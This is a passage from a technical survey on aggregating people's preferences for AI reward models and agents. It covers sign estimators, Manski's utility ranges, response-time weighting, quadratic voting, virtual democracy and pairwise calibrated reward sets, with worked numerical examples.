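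Counting contradictions is hard to optimise, because the count stays the same until a small change in the scores reverses a pair. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve that gets steeper during training. They warn against using a standard convex loss instead, because that would essentially bring back the usual reward-model fit.

For utilities that are weighted sums of features, Aouad and colleagues prove that the estimator finds the direction of the average weights but not their size. (A later section covers what else can be identified in such linear models.) The estimator's error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3) for *n* comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. With earlier methods of similar generality, the error shrinks more like n^(−1/d) for *d* features, which makes them impractical for reward models with thousands of features.

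### Why the usual fit discounts firm preferences

Aouad and colleagues also work out how the usual Bradley–Terry fit weights people. They assume linear utilities and comparisons whose feature differences follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights then point in the direction of

Σ wᵢθᵢ,

where θᵢ is person *i*'s list of feature weights, and wᵢ is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, with *p* the person's chance of choosing the first answer. A comparison contributes 0.25 to this average if the person is undecided, but only about 0.01 if they are 99% sure. People with firm preferences therefore get less weight, whereas a true average would weight everyone's θᵢ equally.

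People with extremely firm preferences still influence the fit, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that it ignores them. As θᵢ grows, wᵢ falls in inverse proportion, so their product levels off instead of falling to zero. If one person's utility gaps are typically about 1 and another's about 10, the second person has about 1.9 times as much influence on the fit, whereas a true average would give them ten times as much. Everyone with very firm preferences therefore has about the same influence, much as in an ordinary vote.

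Some of this discounting may be desirable, because some people's choices look firm only because they make fewer mistakes.

### Simulated personas

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o mini read a summary of each persona and estimated the probability that the persona would prefer the first answer in each of 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a list of 2,880 feature weights to each persona and treated the average of these lists as the truth. They then simulated individual choices and gave them to both methods without identifying which persona had made each choice.

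With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was about 63° for the usual fit and 41° for the sign estimator. (An angle of 90° would mean the estimated weights were unrelated to the true ones.) The usual fit ranked about 12% of answer pairs in the opposite order from the true average, and the sign estimator about 8%. When the researchers increased the variance between personas twelvefold, these rates rose to 18% and 11%.

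They also tried a method that sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each. With two groups, it did better than the usual fit but worse than the sign estimator, even though it used information about which answers came from the same person. It did worse with three or five groups than with two.

Aouad and colleagues didn't make the personas symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. But on a typical question, two personas differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to choose the first answer. The simulated choices also followed the logistic model exactly, with the same β for everyone, so the experiment can't test whether real people's choices do. The usual fit's angle was already 63° with modest differences between personas and rose only to 74° with the largest ones, so some of its error may have causes other than disagreement, such as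 limited data.

### When symmetry fails

The population at the start of this section is asymmetric. The larger group, 66.2% of people, is 1.35 above the average, and the other 33.8% are 2.65 below it. If the larger group grows to 67%, X gets 50.5% of the votes and the sign estimator selects it, although the average gain is still −0.32. The average becomes positive only when the larger group exceeds 75%.

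Aouad and colleagues use a similar population to criticise the usual fit. In their example, 70% of people gain 1 from X and 30% lose some larger amount M. The usual fit ranks X first however large M is, so it can cause an unlimited loss. But the sign estimator also ranks X first, because both methods follow the majority when there are only two options.

Symmetry in effect assumes that a lukewarm majority never faces a minority with much more to lose. Pivato calls a population *concordant* if majority voting and average utility favour the same option and, according to Manski, considers this a mild assumption. It may be mild when people differ by taste, with many small influences in both directions. Aouad and colleagues note that the most common economic models of varied tastes use normal distributions, which are symmetric. The assumption is much less plausible when an answer slightly benefits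 most people and seriously harms a few, as in the earlier example of the admissions chatbot that leaves out Pell Grants.

Votes provide a partial test of symmetry. Average utilities rank the options without cycles, so if every pair of options is symmetric, the majority preferences can't form a cycle either. A majority cycle in a large sample is therefore evidence against symmetry. The absence of a cycle doesn't confirm symmetry, and the test requires at least three options because two can't form a cycle.

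### A range instead of an estimate

Manski assumes less about people and accepts a less precise answer. He considers a vote between a status quo, A, and a proposal, B. Everyone votes for the option they prefer, without errors, and utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a scale that is comparable between people. Since people already live with A, a planner can measure their utility under it, so only their utility under B is unknown.

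Someone who votes for B must value it somewhere between their utility for A and 1. Someone who votes for A must value B somewhere between 0 and their utility for A. Write *s* for the share who vote for B, a₁ for the average utility of A among those people, and a₀ for its average among everyone else. Then the average utility of B lies between

s·a₁ and s + (1 − s)·a₀.

Suppose 60% of people vote for B. Their average utility under A is 0.3, and everyone else's is 0.7. The group's average utility under A is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. Its average utility under B is between 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

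This range always includes the average utility of A, because everyone might be almost indifferent. The vote therefore never proves which option is better, and the planner needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Manski considers three:

- A planner who wants the best guaranteed average always keeps the status quo, because B's average might be lower. (This is maximin applied to uncertainty about the average, not to the worst-off person.)
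- A planner who takes the midpoint of the range as their estimate compares 0.53 with 0.46 and chooses B.
- A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible mistake also chooses B. Keeping A could cost up to 0.88 − 0.46 = 0.42, while switching to B could cost up to 0.46 − 0.18 = 0.28.

The midpoint is halfway between A's average utility and B's vote share, so the second and third planners both choose B exactly when its vote share is higher than A's average utility. If the average utility of the status quo is 0.7, a proposal needs more than 70% of the votes, but if it is 0.3, more than 30% is enough. Majority rule requires more than 50% in both cases. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure whose threshold rises with how well off people already are.

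This threshold depends on the endpoints of the scale. If nobody's utility could realistically fall below 0.4, making 0.4 the new zero would change the status quo's utility from 0.7 to 0.5, so 60% of the votes would now be enough. Manski's example of a suitable scale comes from health economics, where 0 means being dead and 1 means perfect health. An agent that chooses between chatbot answers has no such obvious scale, and would also need to know people's utilities for the current answer, which votes don't provide.

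### How people interpret rankings

Ambuehl and Bernheim studied how people choose for a group when they see only its members' rankings. They recruited 405 Swiss university students to act as planners for groups of five online workers. Each option divided five tasks among the workers. The planners saw the options only as abstract symbols, along with each worker's ranking of them, so they couldn't favour tasks they liked themselves. They chose for 17 different sets of rankings over three options, plus some additional cases. One planner in four was matched with a real group, and nobody knew which decision might count.

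In one case, three workers ranked the options C, B, A and two ranked them A, B, C. C was the majority's favourite and B was everyone's second choice. About 61% of planners chose B and 38% chose C. When four workers ranked them C, B, A and one ranked them A, B, C, the share of planners who chose B fell to 29%.

Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each planner's choices to the closest of 22 voting rules and their reversed versions. For scoring rules, they set first place at 1 and last place at 0, and estimated the value of second place:

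- 62.5% of planners valued second place at more than 0.5, and so favoured compromises even more than Borda does.
- Fewer than 5% followed Condorcet's majority rule.
- About 1% followed plurality.

The two most common rules were Borda and one that gives second place a score of more than 0.8, which comes close to minimising the number of last places. The rules fitted well, and 42% of planners matched their rule in all 17 cases.

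The planners seem to have used the rankings partly as evidence of intensity. When the researchers made an unchosen option unavailable but still showed where the workers ranked it, planners mostly kept their original choice. When the researchers also removed the option from the rankings, many planners changed their choice. Arrow's independence condition forbids this kind of inference, while Borda's defenders recommend it. The planners also predicted how much the workers would need to be paid to do their first-, second- and third-ranked tasks, and those predictions correlated with how much the planners valued each rank.

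But the correlation didn't explain everything. Someone who values second place at 0.9 may believe, like the agent with *q* = 0.9, that people are happy with most options, or may want to protect whoever would be worst off. In *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, a revised version of the study, Ambühl and Bernheim (2024) conclude that people care about ranks both in themselves and as evidence of utility. An agent that copied these planners would therefore adopt some of their views about fairness along with their guesses about how strong people's preferences are.

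In the 2021 version, Ambuehl and Bernheim found that general population samples from the United States and Sweden showed a preference for compromise similar to that of the Swiss students when deciding how to allocate donations to charities. The Swiss students also made choices about donations to political parties, which their choices about work tasks predicted well, although the mix of rules differed slightly.

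## What extra information reveals how strongly people care?

Well-chosen questions can reveal how strongly a person cares about one thing compared with another. Comparing that strength between people still requires an assumption, which differs from method to method.

### One comparison per person

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of features, φ, such as how blunt and how detailed it is. Each person has a list of weights, θ, and their utility for an answer is the weighted sum θ · φ. Everyone's θ has length 1, so the squares of the weights add up to 1. If q is the first answer's features minus the second's, a person prefers the first answer when θ · q is positive.

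Here is an example with two features:

| | Weight on bluntness | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 people | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Each of 40 people | −0.96 | 0.28 |
| Average | −0.216 | 0.688 |

Suppose one answer is blunter than another by 1 unit and equally detailed. It gets 60% of the votes but lowers average utility by 0.216. If it is also less detailed by 0.3, the majority's gain of 0.28 becomes a loss, because 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.96 = −0.008, and support falls from 60% to zero. The majority gives up bluntness for a small amount of detail, so the agent can tell, without asking anyone how much they care, that the majority doesn't care much about bluntness.

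Ge and colleagues prove that such trade-offs reveal the average weights even if each person answers only one question. The agent chooses the direction of q at random for each question, so that every direction is equally likely, and records the answer as +1 or −1. Multiplying each answer by its q and averaging gives a multiple of θ. With two features, the calculation is short:

1. Rotate the axes so that θ = (1, 0), and write q = (cos t, sin t), where t is a random angle.
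2. The person's answer is the sign of cos t. The first coordinate of the answer times q is therefore |cos t|, which averages 2/π ≈ 0.64.
3. The second coordinate is sin t or −sin t. It averages zero, because directions on either side of θ cancel out.
4. So the average of sign(θ · q) q is (2/π)θ. The factor is the same for everyone, so averaging over random people and random questions gives 2/π times the mean of θ. Multiplying by π/2 recovers the mean.

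The average utility of any answer is then the mean vector times the answer's features. Aouad and colleagues also recovered average weights from anonymous comparisons, but they assumed that people differ symmetrically, which isn't true in this example.

With more features, the factor shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where *d* is the number of features, so the agent needs more data. With 1,000 features, the agent needs about 157,000 answers to bring the typical error in the mean vector down to 0.1, and four times as many to halve that error.

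The main results assume that people make no mistakes, but Ge and colleagues extend them to noisy choices. If everyone's errors follow the same curve, the symmetry in step 3 still holds and only the constant changes. It is harder to meet the requirement that the agent be able to produce pairs of answers that differ in any chosen direction. Ordinary chatbot answers are unlikely to cover thousands of features evenly.

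### What equal lengths assume

The impossibility proof in the previous section, based on work by Shirali and colleagues, multiplies some people's utilities and adds indifferent people to compensate. Neither step is possible if everyone's weight vector must have the same nonzero length, because multiplying a person's utilities would lengthen their vector and an indifferent person's weights would all be zero.

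The answers can't show whether the lengths are equal. If the 40 people in the example cared ten times as much about both features, their answers would be the same. Assuming equal lengths is therefore an interpersonal comparison, like using the unit-sum and unit-range scales in the section on distortion. It gives everyone the same total concern to divide among the features.

What counts as the same total also depends on how the features are measured. Suppose we measure detail in units a quarter of the size, so that everyone's weight on detail falls to a quarter of its previous value, and then rescale all the vectors to length 1. The majority's weight on bluntness rises to 0.76, while the minority's stays close to −1. The average weight on bluntness changes from −0.216 to about +0.057, so the agent now favours blunter answers. With a real language model, the units come from an embedding that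 was not designed for comparing people.

### Two comparisons, or one graded comparison

One comparison per person doesn't reveal how much people differ. Suppose half the people in one population have weights (1, 0) and half (−1, 0), so they disagree only about bluntness. In a second population, half have (0, 1) and half (0, −1), so they disagree only about detail. Nearly every question splits both populations evenly, and every answer has an average utility of zero in both. But a blunt answer with features (1, 0) gives people utilities of 1 and −1 in the first population and 0 in the second, so an egalitarian needs to know which population made the comparisons.

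We can tell the two populations apart by asking each person two questions. In both questions, one answer is blunter than the other by 1. The blunter answer is also more detailed by 0.1 in the first question and less detailed by 0.1 in the second. People in the first population choose the blunter answer both times or not at all, while people in the second choose it exactly once.

In general, the agent multiplies a person's two answers and the two directions together. Averaging the result over random questions gives a multiple of every product of two of the person's weights. Those products and the mean determine how much utilities vary for any answer.

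Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights. Single comparisons identify the average of any product of an odd number of weights. A product of an even number of weights can be split into two factors, each with an odd number of weights. For example, θ₁²θ₂² is θ₁ times θ₁θ₂². The agent uses a person's first answer to estimate one factor and their second answer to estimate the other. The averages of all the odd and even products together determine the distribution.

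Under Ge and colleagues' bounds, asking each person fewer questions requires a lot more data. For products of four weights, the number of people needed grows like d² if each person answers four questions, but like d¹⁴ if each answers two. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer people.

An agent that knows the mean and spread of people's utilities can maximise average utility minus α times its standard deviation. If one answer gives everyone 0.4, and another gives half the people 1 and the other half 0, this rule prefers the first when α is above 0.2. But if everyone starts with equal utility, giving one person in ten an extra benefit lowers the score when α is above 1/3, even though nobody loses anything. Ge and colleagues also show how to approximate Nash welfare if utilities are positive and lie within known limits. The model sets the zero point by assigning everyone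 a utility of zero for an answer whose features are all zero.

A single graded comparison can replace the two ordinary ones. The agent asks whether one answer is better than the other by at least some amount τ. If that answer is blunter by 1 and τ = 0.5, half the first population would report a strong preference for it, and nobody in the second would. Ge and colleagues prove that this method identifies the whole distribution for almost every τ between 0 and 1. They give no bound on how many people the method needs, because the calculation becomes unstable near certain values of τ. The method also requires "strongly" to mean the same gain for everyone.

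Even splits can also come from people who don't care but have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can distinguish this hidden indifference from lasting differences between people. In the equal-length model, indifference between two different answers has probability zero, so an agent that relies on the model would mistake a population of indifferent people for opposing camps.

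### Choosing the best of three

Another way to learn about the spread is to show each person three answers and ask for their favourite. Suppose the answers have bluntness 1, 0 and −1. Half the people give bluntness a weight of *v*, the other half give it −*v*, and everyone chooses by the Plackett–Luce formula.

| *v* | Result for each pair | Share who choose the middle answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33% |
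| 1 | 50–50 | 24% |
| 2 | 50–50 | 12% |

The pairs look the same whether people care or not, but the middle answer loses support as the two camps move apart.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. If utilities are weighted sums of features, one choice among three or more options per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, under these conditions:

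- Extreme weights are rare enough. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify.
- The features vary in every direction, including by very small amounts.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and answers they see.

Here, everyone's choices must contain the same amount of random error. That error serves as the common unit, so the weights don't need to have equal lengths. The third condition is realistic for annotators who get random prompts, but not for chatbot users, who write their own.

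Chidambaram and colleagues also consider asking each person many pairwise questions. This can identify an individual's weights, but the number of different questions has to grow with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has thousands.

They tested the three-way method on simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. An algorithm alternated between guessing each user's type and training a model for each type. With pairs, the best models for the two opposed types predicted 52% and 55% of choices correctly. With triples, both reached 58%. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Although the types can be identified in principle, the algorithm's models were still well below the 71% to 77% accuracy of models trained on a large dataset with the true types.

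Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar result without features. They assume that people's utilities for *n* options follow a joint normal distribution, and ask how utilities for different options vary together. If all the options have the same average utility, people split evenly between any two of them whatever the correlations are, so pairwise choices can't reveal the correlations. Best-of-three choices identify both the averages and the correlations, apart from the zero point and the overall scale.

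This model lets the agent compare the strength of different people's preferences only by assuming a normal distribution. Each person in the model chooses without errors, so multiplying one person's utilities by ten and another's by two would change no choices. This rescaling would usually make the distribution non-normal, which is the agent's only basis for ruling it out.

The number of answers needed grows roughly like n², which is close to the best possible rate. But the guarantee contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Since three options have six rankings, γ is at most 1/6 and this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of answers grows with n, but not for deciding how many people to ask.

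Including correlations improved predictions only modestly on real data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues predicted which of two options a person would prefer from their ranking of four others. On one set of sushi rankings, the correlated model was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a model without correlations. On jokes and films there was little or no difference. But correlations did change the best two-item menu, from fatty tuna and ordinary tuna to tuna and sea urchin, which some people love and others dislike. The best one-item menu was fatty tuna under all the models.

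### How long people take

People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of choice in psychology, describes a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total drifts up or down at an average rate of *v*, the utility difference between the two options. The person chooses the first option when the total reaches *b* and the second when it reaches −*b*. This gives

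P(first option) = σ(2bv) and average time = b tanh(bv)/v,

or b² if v = 0. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model with an inverse temperature of 2b.

Response times contain information that choices lack. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) point out that nearly unanimous choices reveal little about the strength of a preference. With b = 1, a person chooses the better option 99.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 99.97% if it is 4. Telling these rates apart would take thousands of choices, but the average response time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25.

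Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward function. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop that assumption and recover the average utility difference from one anonymous choice per person. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and take the mean. There is only one smooth weighting that gives the right answer for every population. With b = 1, its values are:

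| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the tied vote at the start of the previous section, 66.2% of people gain 1 from X and 33.8% lose 3. β was 1 in that example, so *b* is 0.5. Votes for X take an average time of 0.23 and votes for Y take 0.18, because most votes for Y come from people with a lot to lose. If nobody cared, both would take 0.25. The weighted mean equals the true average of −0.35, even though the vote is tied.

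The agent doesn't need to know the threshold *b* in advance. Very fast answers are rarer when *b* is higher, however strongly people feel, so Echenique and colleagues estimate *b* from how rare those answers are. With unlimited data, the option selected this way loses no average utility, so the limits on what an agent can achieve from choices alone no longer apply.

To test this on real data, the researchers used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a small payment today and a larger one up to a year later. They drew anonymous samples of these choices and compared the estimated weights on money and delay with the average of 98 individual fits. With 5,000 choices, the time-based estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to that average, an error of about 4°. The usual fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, an error of 6° or 7°, so it was already good on this two-feature task. The individual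 fits also came from Bradley–Terry, so they measured each person's utilities in units of that person's own errors.

Other evidence is encouraging but indirect. Sawarni and colleagues report that the method in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) learned from substantially less data by using response times, in a setting where the agent chose the questions. Their own method had lower error on a set of about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength without modelling their full distribution, and discusses how complicated the relationship between response time and strength can be.

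Reading time makes response times harder to interpret. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time before a person starts deciding is often treated as constant for images, but for text it may depend on the content. If someone decides in 0.1 after reading for 0.4, the recorded time is 0.5 and their weight drops from 9 to 1. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for this, but an agent still needs a good estimate of how long each person reads.

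Habit and difficulty cause other errors. Someone who takes the usual snack without thinking seems to feel strongly about it. Someone comparing two long medical explanations may take minutes even though the choice matters a great deal to them. People spot a typo quickly, though they hardly care about it. Fast answers also get so much weight that an accidental click at 0.01 would count as 99 (with b = 1).

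Response times do help with one earlier problem. Ann chose A over B 95% of the time and Ben 73%, which could mean that she cares three times as much or that she is more careful. If she cares three times as much, the model predicts that she decides in about two-thirds of Ben's time. If she is more careful, with three times his threshold, it predicts that she takes nearly six times as long as he does. But she might also see the difference between A and B more clearly, which would speed her up in the same way as caring more. The anonymous method can't even separate caring from carefulness for individuals, because it assumes that everyone has the same threshold.

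### Asking people directly

An agent can also ask about strength openly. This table compares five ways to do it:

| Method | Question | Formal gain | Burden | What must mean the same to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is this, from 0 to 10? | The mean rating measures average utility | A number for every option | Every point on the scale |
| Strength label | Is X slightly better or much better? | Votes count in proportion to stakes | One extra judgment per comparison | "Slightly" and "much" |
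| Threshold approval | Is this worth at least *t* to you? | With random *t*, the share of yes answers measures average utility | A yes or no for every option | The threshold *t* |
| Numerical queries | A ranking, then a few values | A fixed limit on the welfare loss | A full ranking and some numbers | The zero and the unit |
| Vote budget | How would you divide 100 credits among these issues? | Votes in proportion to relative stakes | Several issues at once | A full budget |

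Ratings require the most information from people and depend most on how people use numbers. As the example with Ben's harsh grades showed, a change in rating style can change the winner. Rescaling each person's ratings to the same range removes differences in style, but it also removes real differences in how much people have at stake. Another remedy is to have everyone rate the same reference cases, which works if those cases are equally good for everyone. Sawarni and colleagues add that ratings and confidence scores take more effort and complicate the interface.

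Strength labels are easier to give, and many preference datasets already include them, according to Ge and colleagues. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two ways the HelpSteer2-Preference project uses them to train reward models. One multiplies each comparison's loss by its strength label, and the other shifts the target score gap.

With two options, the first method amounts to a weighted vote. In the first population of the running example, 55 people prefer A to B by 0.1 and 45 prefer B by 1. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 3, B wins by 135 to 55. But these weights count each B supporter's preference as only three times as strong as an A supporter's, when it is ten times as strong. If only 20 people preferred B and 80 preferred A, B would lose by 60 to 80, even though the actual strengths would total 20 for B and 8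 for A.

Threshold approvals avoid this compression if the agent draws each person's threshold independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Someone who values an option at 0.9 then approves it 90% of the time. In the first population, A gets 55% approval on average and B gets 94.5%, which equal their average utilities.

The same method works for comparisons. If the agent asks whether X is better than Y by at least *t*, where *t* is chosen at random between −1 and 1, the chance of a yes follows the linear rule from the previous section. Here people can answer truthfully, because the agent supplies the randomness. But they have to know what a threshold of 0.3 means. The agent could express it in money or waiting time, but a dollar or an hour is worth more to some people than to others.

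Numerical queries are useful when the list of options is long. Ge and colleagues cite work by Amanatidis and colleagues (2021) as evidence that even a little cardinal information can reduce distortion. A simple scheme illustrates why. Suppose each person has ranked 1,000 options, and no utility is below zero:

1. Ask each person for the value of their favourite, *v*.
2. Find the last option in their ranking that is worth at least v/2. Each question about an option's value halves the possible positions, so this takes about 10 questions.
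3. Do the same for v/4, v/8 and so on down to v/2,048.
4. Treat each option as worth the highest of these thresholds that it reaches, or zero if it reaches none, and choose the option with the highest total.

This takes at most 111 questions per person instead of 1,000. The chosen option has at least a quarter of the best possible average utility, because rounding loses at most a factor of two and the values below v/2,048 make up at most half of the best option's total. Deterministic rules that use only rankings can lose a factor of order m² with *m* options. Still, 111 numerical questions are a lot to ask, and someone who doubles all their numbers doubles their influence.

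A vote budget prevents that by giving everyone the same number of credits. Under *quadratic voting*, casting *k* votes on an issue costs k² credits. Each further vote costs more than the last, so people who care about several issues have a reason to spread their votes. If every vote is equally likely to affect the result on any issue, the best plan is to vote in proportion to one's stakes. (A later section covers people who exaggerate or vote strategically.)

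Suppose bluntness and detail are two separate issues, and the 100 people in the first example of this section each have 100 credits. Each of the 60 casts 2.8 votes for bluntness and 9.6 for detail, which uses 7.84 + 92.16 = 100 credits. Each of the 40 casts 9.6 votes against bluntness and 2.8 for detail. Bluntness loses by 384 votes to 168, a margin of 216, which matches its average weight of −0.216. They match because a quadratic budget makes the squares of each person's votes add up to the same number, which gives everyone a vector of equal length, as Ge and colleagues assume.

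It therefore has the same weakness. Someone who barely cares about any of the issues has as many credits as someone whose livelihood depends on them. The budget also works only when there are several issues. If there is only one, everyone can spend all 100 credits on it and cast ten votes, and the result is an ordinary majority vote.

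## How is an agent built to learn and act on a group's votes?

A complete design has to settle what the agent learns about people, where it combines their preferences, and whether everyone gets the same behaviour.

| Design | What the agent learns | How it combines people | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual democracy | A model of each voter | A vote among the predicted ballots | One decision for everyone |
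| Several reward functions | A few reward models that together match the split on each pair | It keeps them apart | A range of answers, or one of them |
| Groupwise learning | A lottery for each group | A mix of the lotteries of a user's groups | Different lotteries for different users |
| Policy aggregation | Each person's reward function | A vote over whole policies | One policy for everyone |
| Value-system learning | What each value means, and how people weigh the values | Shared weights within each cluster of people | One policy per cluster |

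### Predicting each person's ballot

An agent can't hold an election before every decision, but it can learn to predict how each person would vote. An early example used data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people into a system that makes such choices:

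1. *Collect comparisons.* A session on the website has 13 dilemmas. Each outcome has 23 features, such as how many people of each type it affects and whether they are crossing legally.
2. *Model each voter.* The agent assumes that a voter's utility for an outcome x is a weighted sum of its features, w · x, with Thurstone's normal errors. The chance of choosing x over y is then Φ(w · (x − y)), and the agent looks for the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.
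3. *Summarise.* A car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the agent averages all the voters' weights in advance.
4. *Decide.* In a new dilemma, the agent chooses the outcome with the highest utility under the average weights.

Step 4 doesn't seem to involve a voting rule, and Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule makes no difference there. If a single Thurstone or Plackett–Luce model generates all the ballots, the option with the highest utility in that model wins or ties under Borda, Copeland, plurality and any other rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support.

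But real ballots don't come from a single model, and the choice of rule still has to be made, now at step 3. Suppose two-thirds of the voters put x ahead of y by 1 and the rest put y ahead by 3. The individual models predict that x would get 56% of the votes, but the average weights put y ahead by a third of a unit, so the agent chooses y. In effect, the system maximises average utility, with each voter's utility measured relative to the size of that voter's errors.

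Noothigattu and colleagues tested their summary of the individual voters' models on 3,000 new dilemmas. It chose the same outcome as a Borda count over rankings sampled from those models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This test did not measure whether the models agree with the people. In a simulation with ten features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter gave the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 did so 92.4% of the time. The Moral Machine has only about 14 comparisons per voter, which Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge may be too few.

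With 14 answers and 23 weights, some list of weights will usually fit a voter's answers perfectly. No finite weights then maximise the likelihood, as in the earlier example of someone who always chooses A over B. The size of each voter's weights, and so the voter's influence on the average, depends on details of the fitting method. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) reduces this problem by modelling individuals as members of groups, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights.

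*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a more basic objection, that judging a machine's ethics this way makes survey data a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues propose the vote only as a last resort, when every technical and legal option has failed and nobody can specify the right principles. They also concede that it is debatable whether gender and profession should affect who lives. The objection is weaker when people vote on their own affairs, because their preferences are then part of what makes a decision good.

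*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which food pantry or housing authority should get each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them answered about 100 comparisons between possible recipients, which were described by seven features such as the distance from the donor and the date of the last donation. The resulting models predicted their answers about 90% of the time. For each donation, every model ranks hundreds of possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

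*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. The process also made the algorithm distribute donations more fairly and exposed inconsistencies in the organisation's earlier decisions.

### Choosing a rule that tolerates prediction errors

The food project has few voters and no emergency, so it can consult every model and therefore has to choose a voting rule. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for a rule that gives the same result on the predicted ballots as it would on the real ones. They assume that each voter has a true ranking and that the predicted ranking follows a Mallows model centred on it, which makes large errors much rarer than small ones.

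Suppose 55 people rank A one place above B, and 45 rank B ten places above A. If the models order neighbouring options correctly 60% of the time, the Mallows formula implies that they order options ten places apart correctly about 95% of the time. A then gets about 35 predicted votes against B instead of 55, and loses a majority vote it should have won. The errors don't cancel out because they fall mostly on the people who ranked A and B next to each other, all of whom prefer A.

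The Borda count puts B ahead by 45 × 10 − 55 = 395 points on the true ballots. Swapping two neighbours changes the difference between their scores by only two points, and small displacements in opposite directions mostly cancel, so B stays well ahead.

Kahng and colleagues prove that when two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the probability of getting their order wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. They also prove that no rule that always follows a consistent majority ranking, such as Kemeny or Copeland, is robust in this sense.

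The guarantee requires the prediction errors to be independent across voters. If the seven features leave out something that matters to everyone, such as whether a pantry has a refrigerator, all the models will make the same mistake and the Borda result will include it. The argument also doesn't show that Borda's winner is better than the majority's. Someone who favours majority rule might prefer to put more effort into predicting the close comparisons.

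### Keeping several reward functions

Virtual democracy needs to know which answers came from the same person, and many datasets for language models don't record this. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use only the share of annotators who prefer each answer. They train a small set of reward functions, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that favour the first answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In practice they accept an average squared error of at most ε:

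E[(p̂ − p)²] ≤ ε,

where p is the share of annotators and p̂ is the total weight.

In the running example, 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A. A reward function for each ranking, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, is perfectly calibrated. Fine-tuning a policy on each one gives two policies, which a developer can use in several ways. The agent can show the user both answers, draw one of the policies at random according to the weights, or select the policy that suits the user. Here is the average utility in the two populations from the first section:

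| What the agent does | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always answers B | 0.945 | 0.145 |
| Draws a policy by weight | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Gives each user the policy that suits them | 1 | 0.64 |

Drawing at random is a compromise between A and B in both populations. Matching policies to users does best in both, and it doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. But the agent must know which user is which, and matching is possible only when people don't have to share the outcome.

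A calibrated set can be quite small. Suppose we could copy the preferences of *k* randomly chosen annotators. For any pair, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, as in an opinion poll, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five annotators would therefore be enough for ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and the exact vote shares, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one step by step:

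1. Train a reward model to match the vote shares, without first reducing them to majority labels.
2. For each pair, subtract the current set's prediction from the actual share.
3. Train another reward model on what is left over.
4. Add it to the set and readjust all the weights.
5. Repeat until the error on separate validation data stops falling.

They tried this on four datasets, with up to eight reward models built on Llama-3-8B, a small language model. Three datasets averaged 3.5 to 7.6 human annotators per pair, and the fourth used scores from ten models instead. Sets of two to four reward models usually matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

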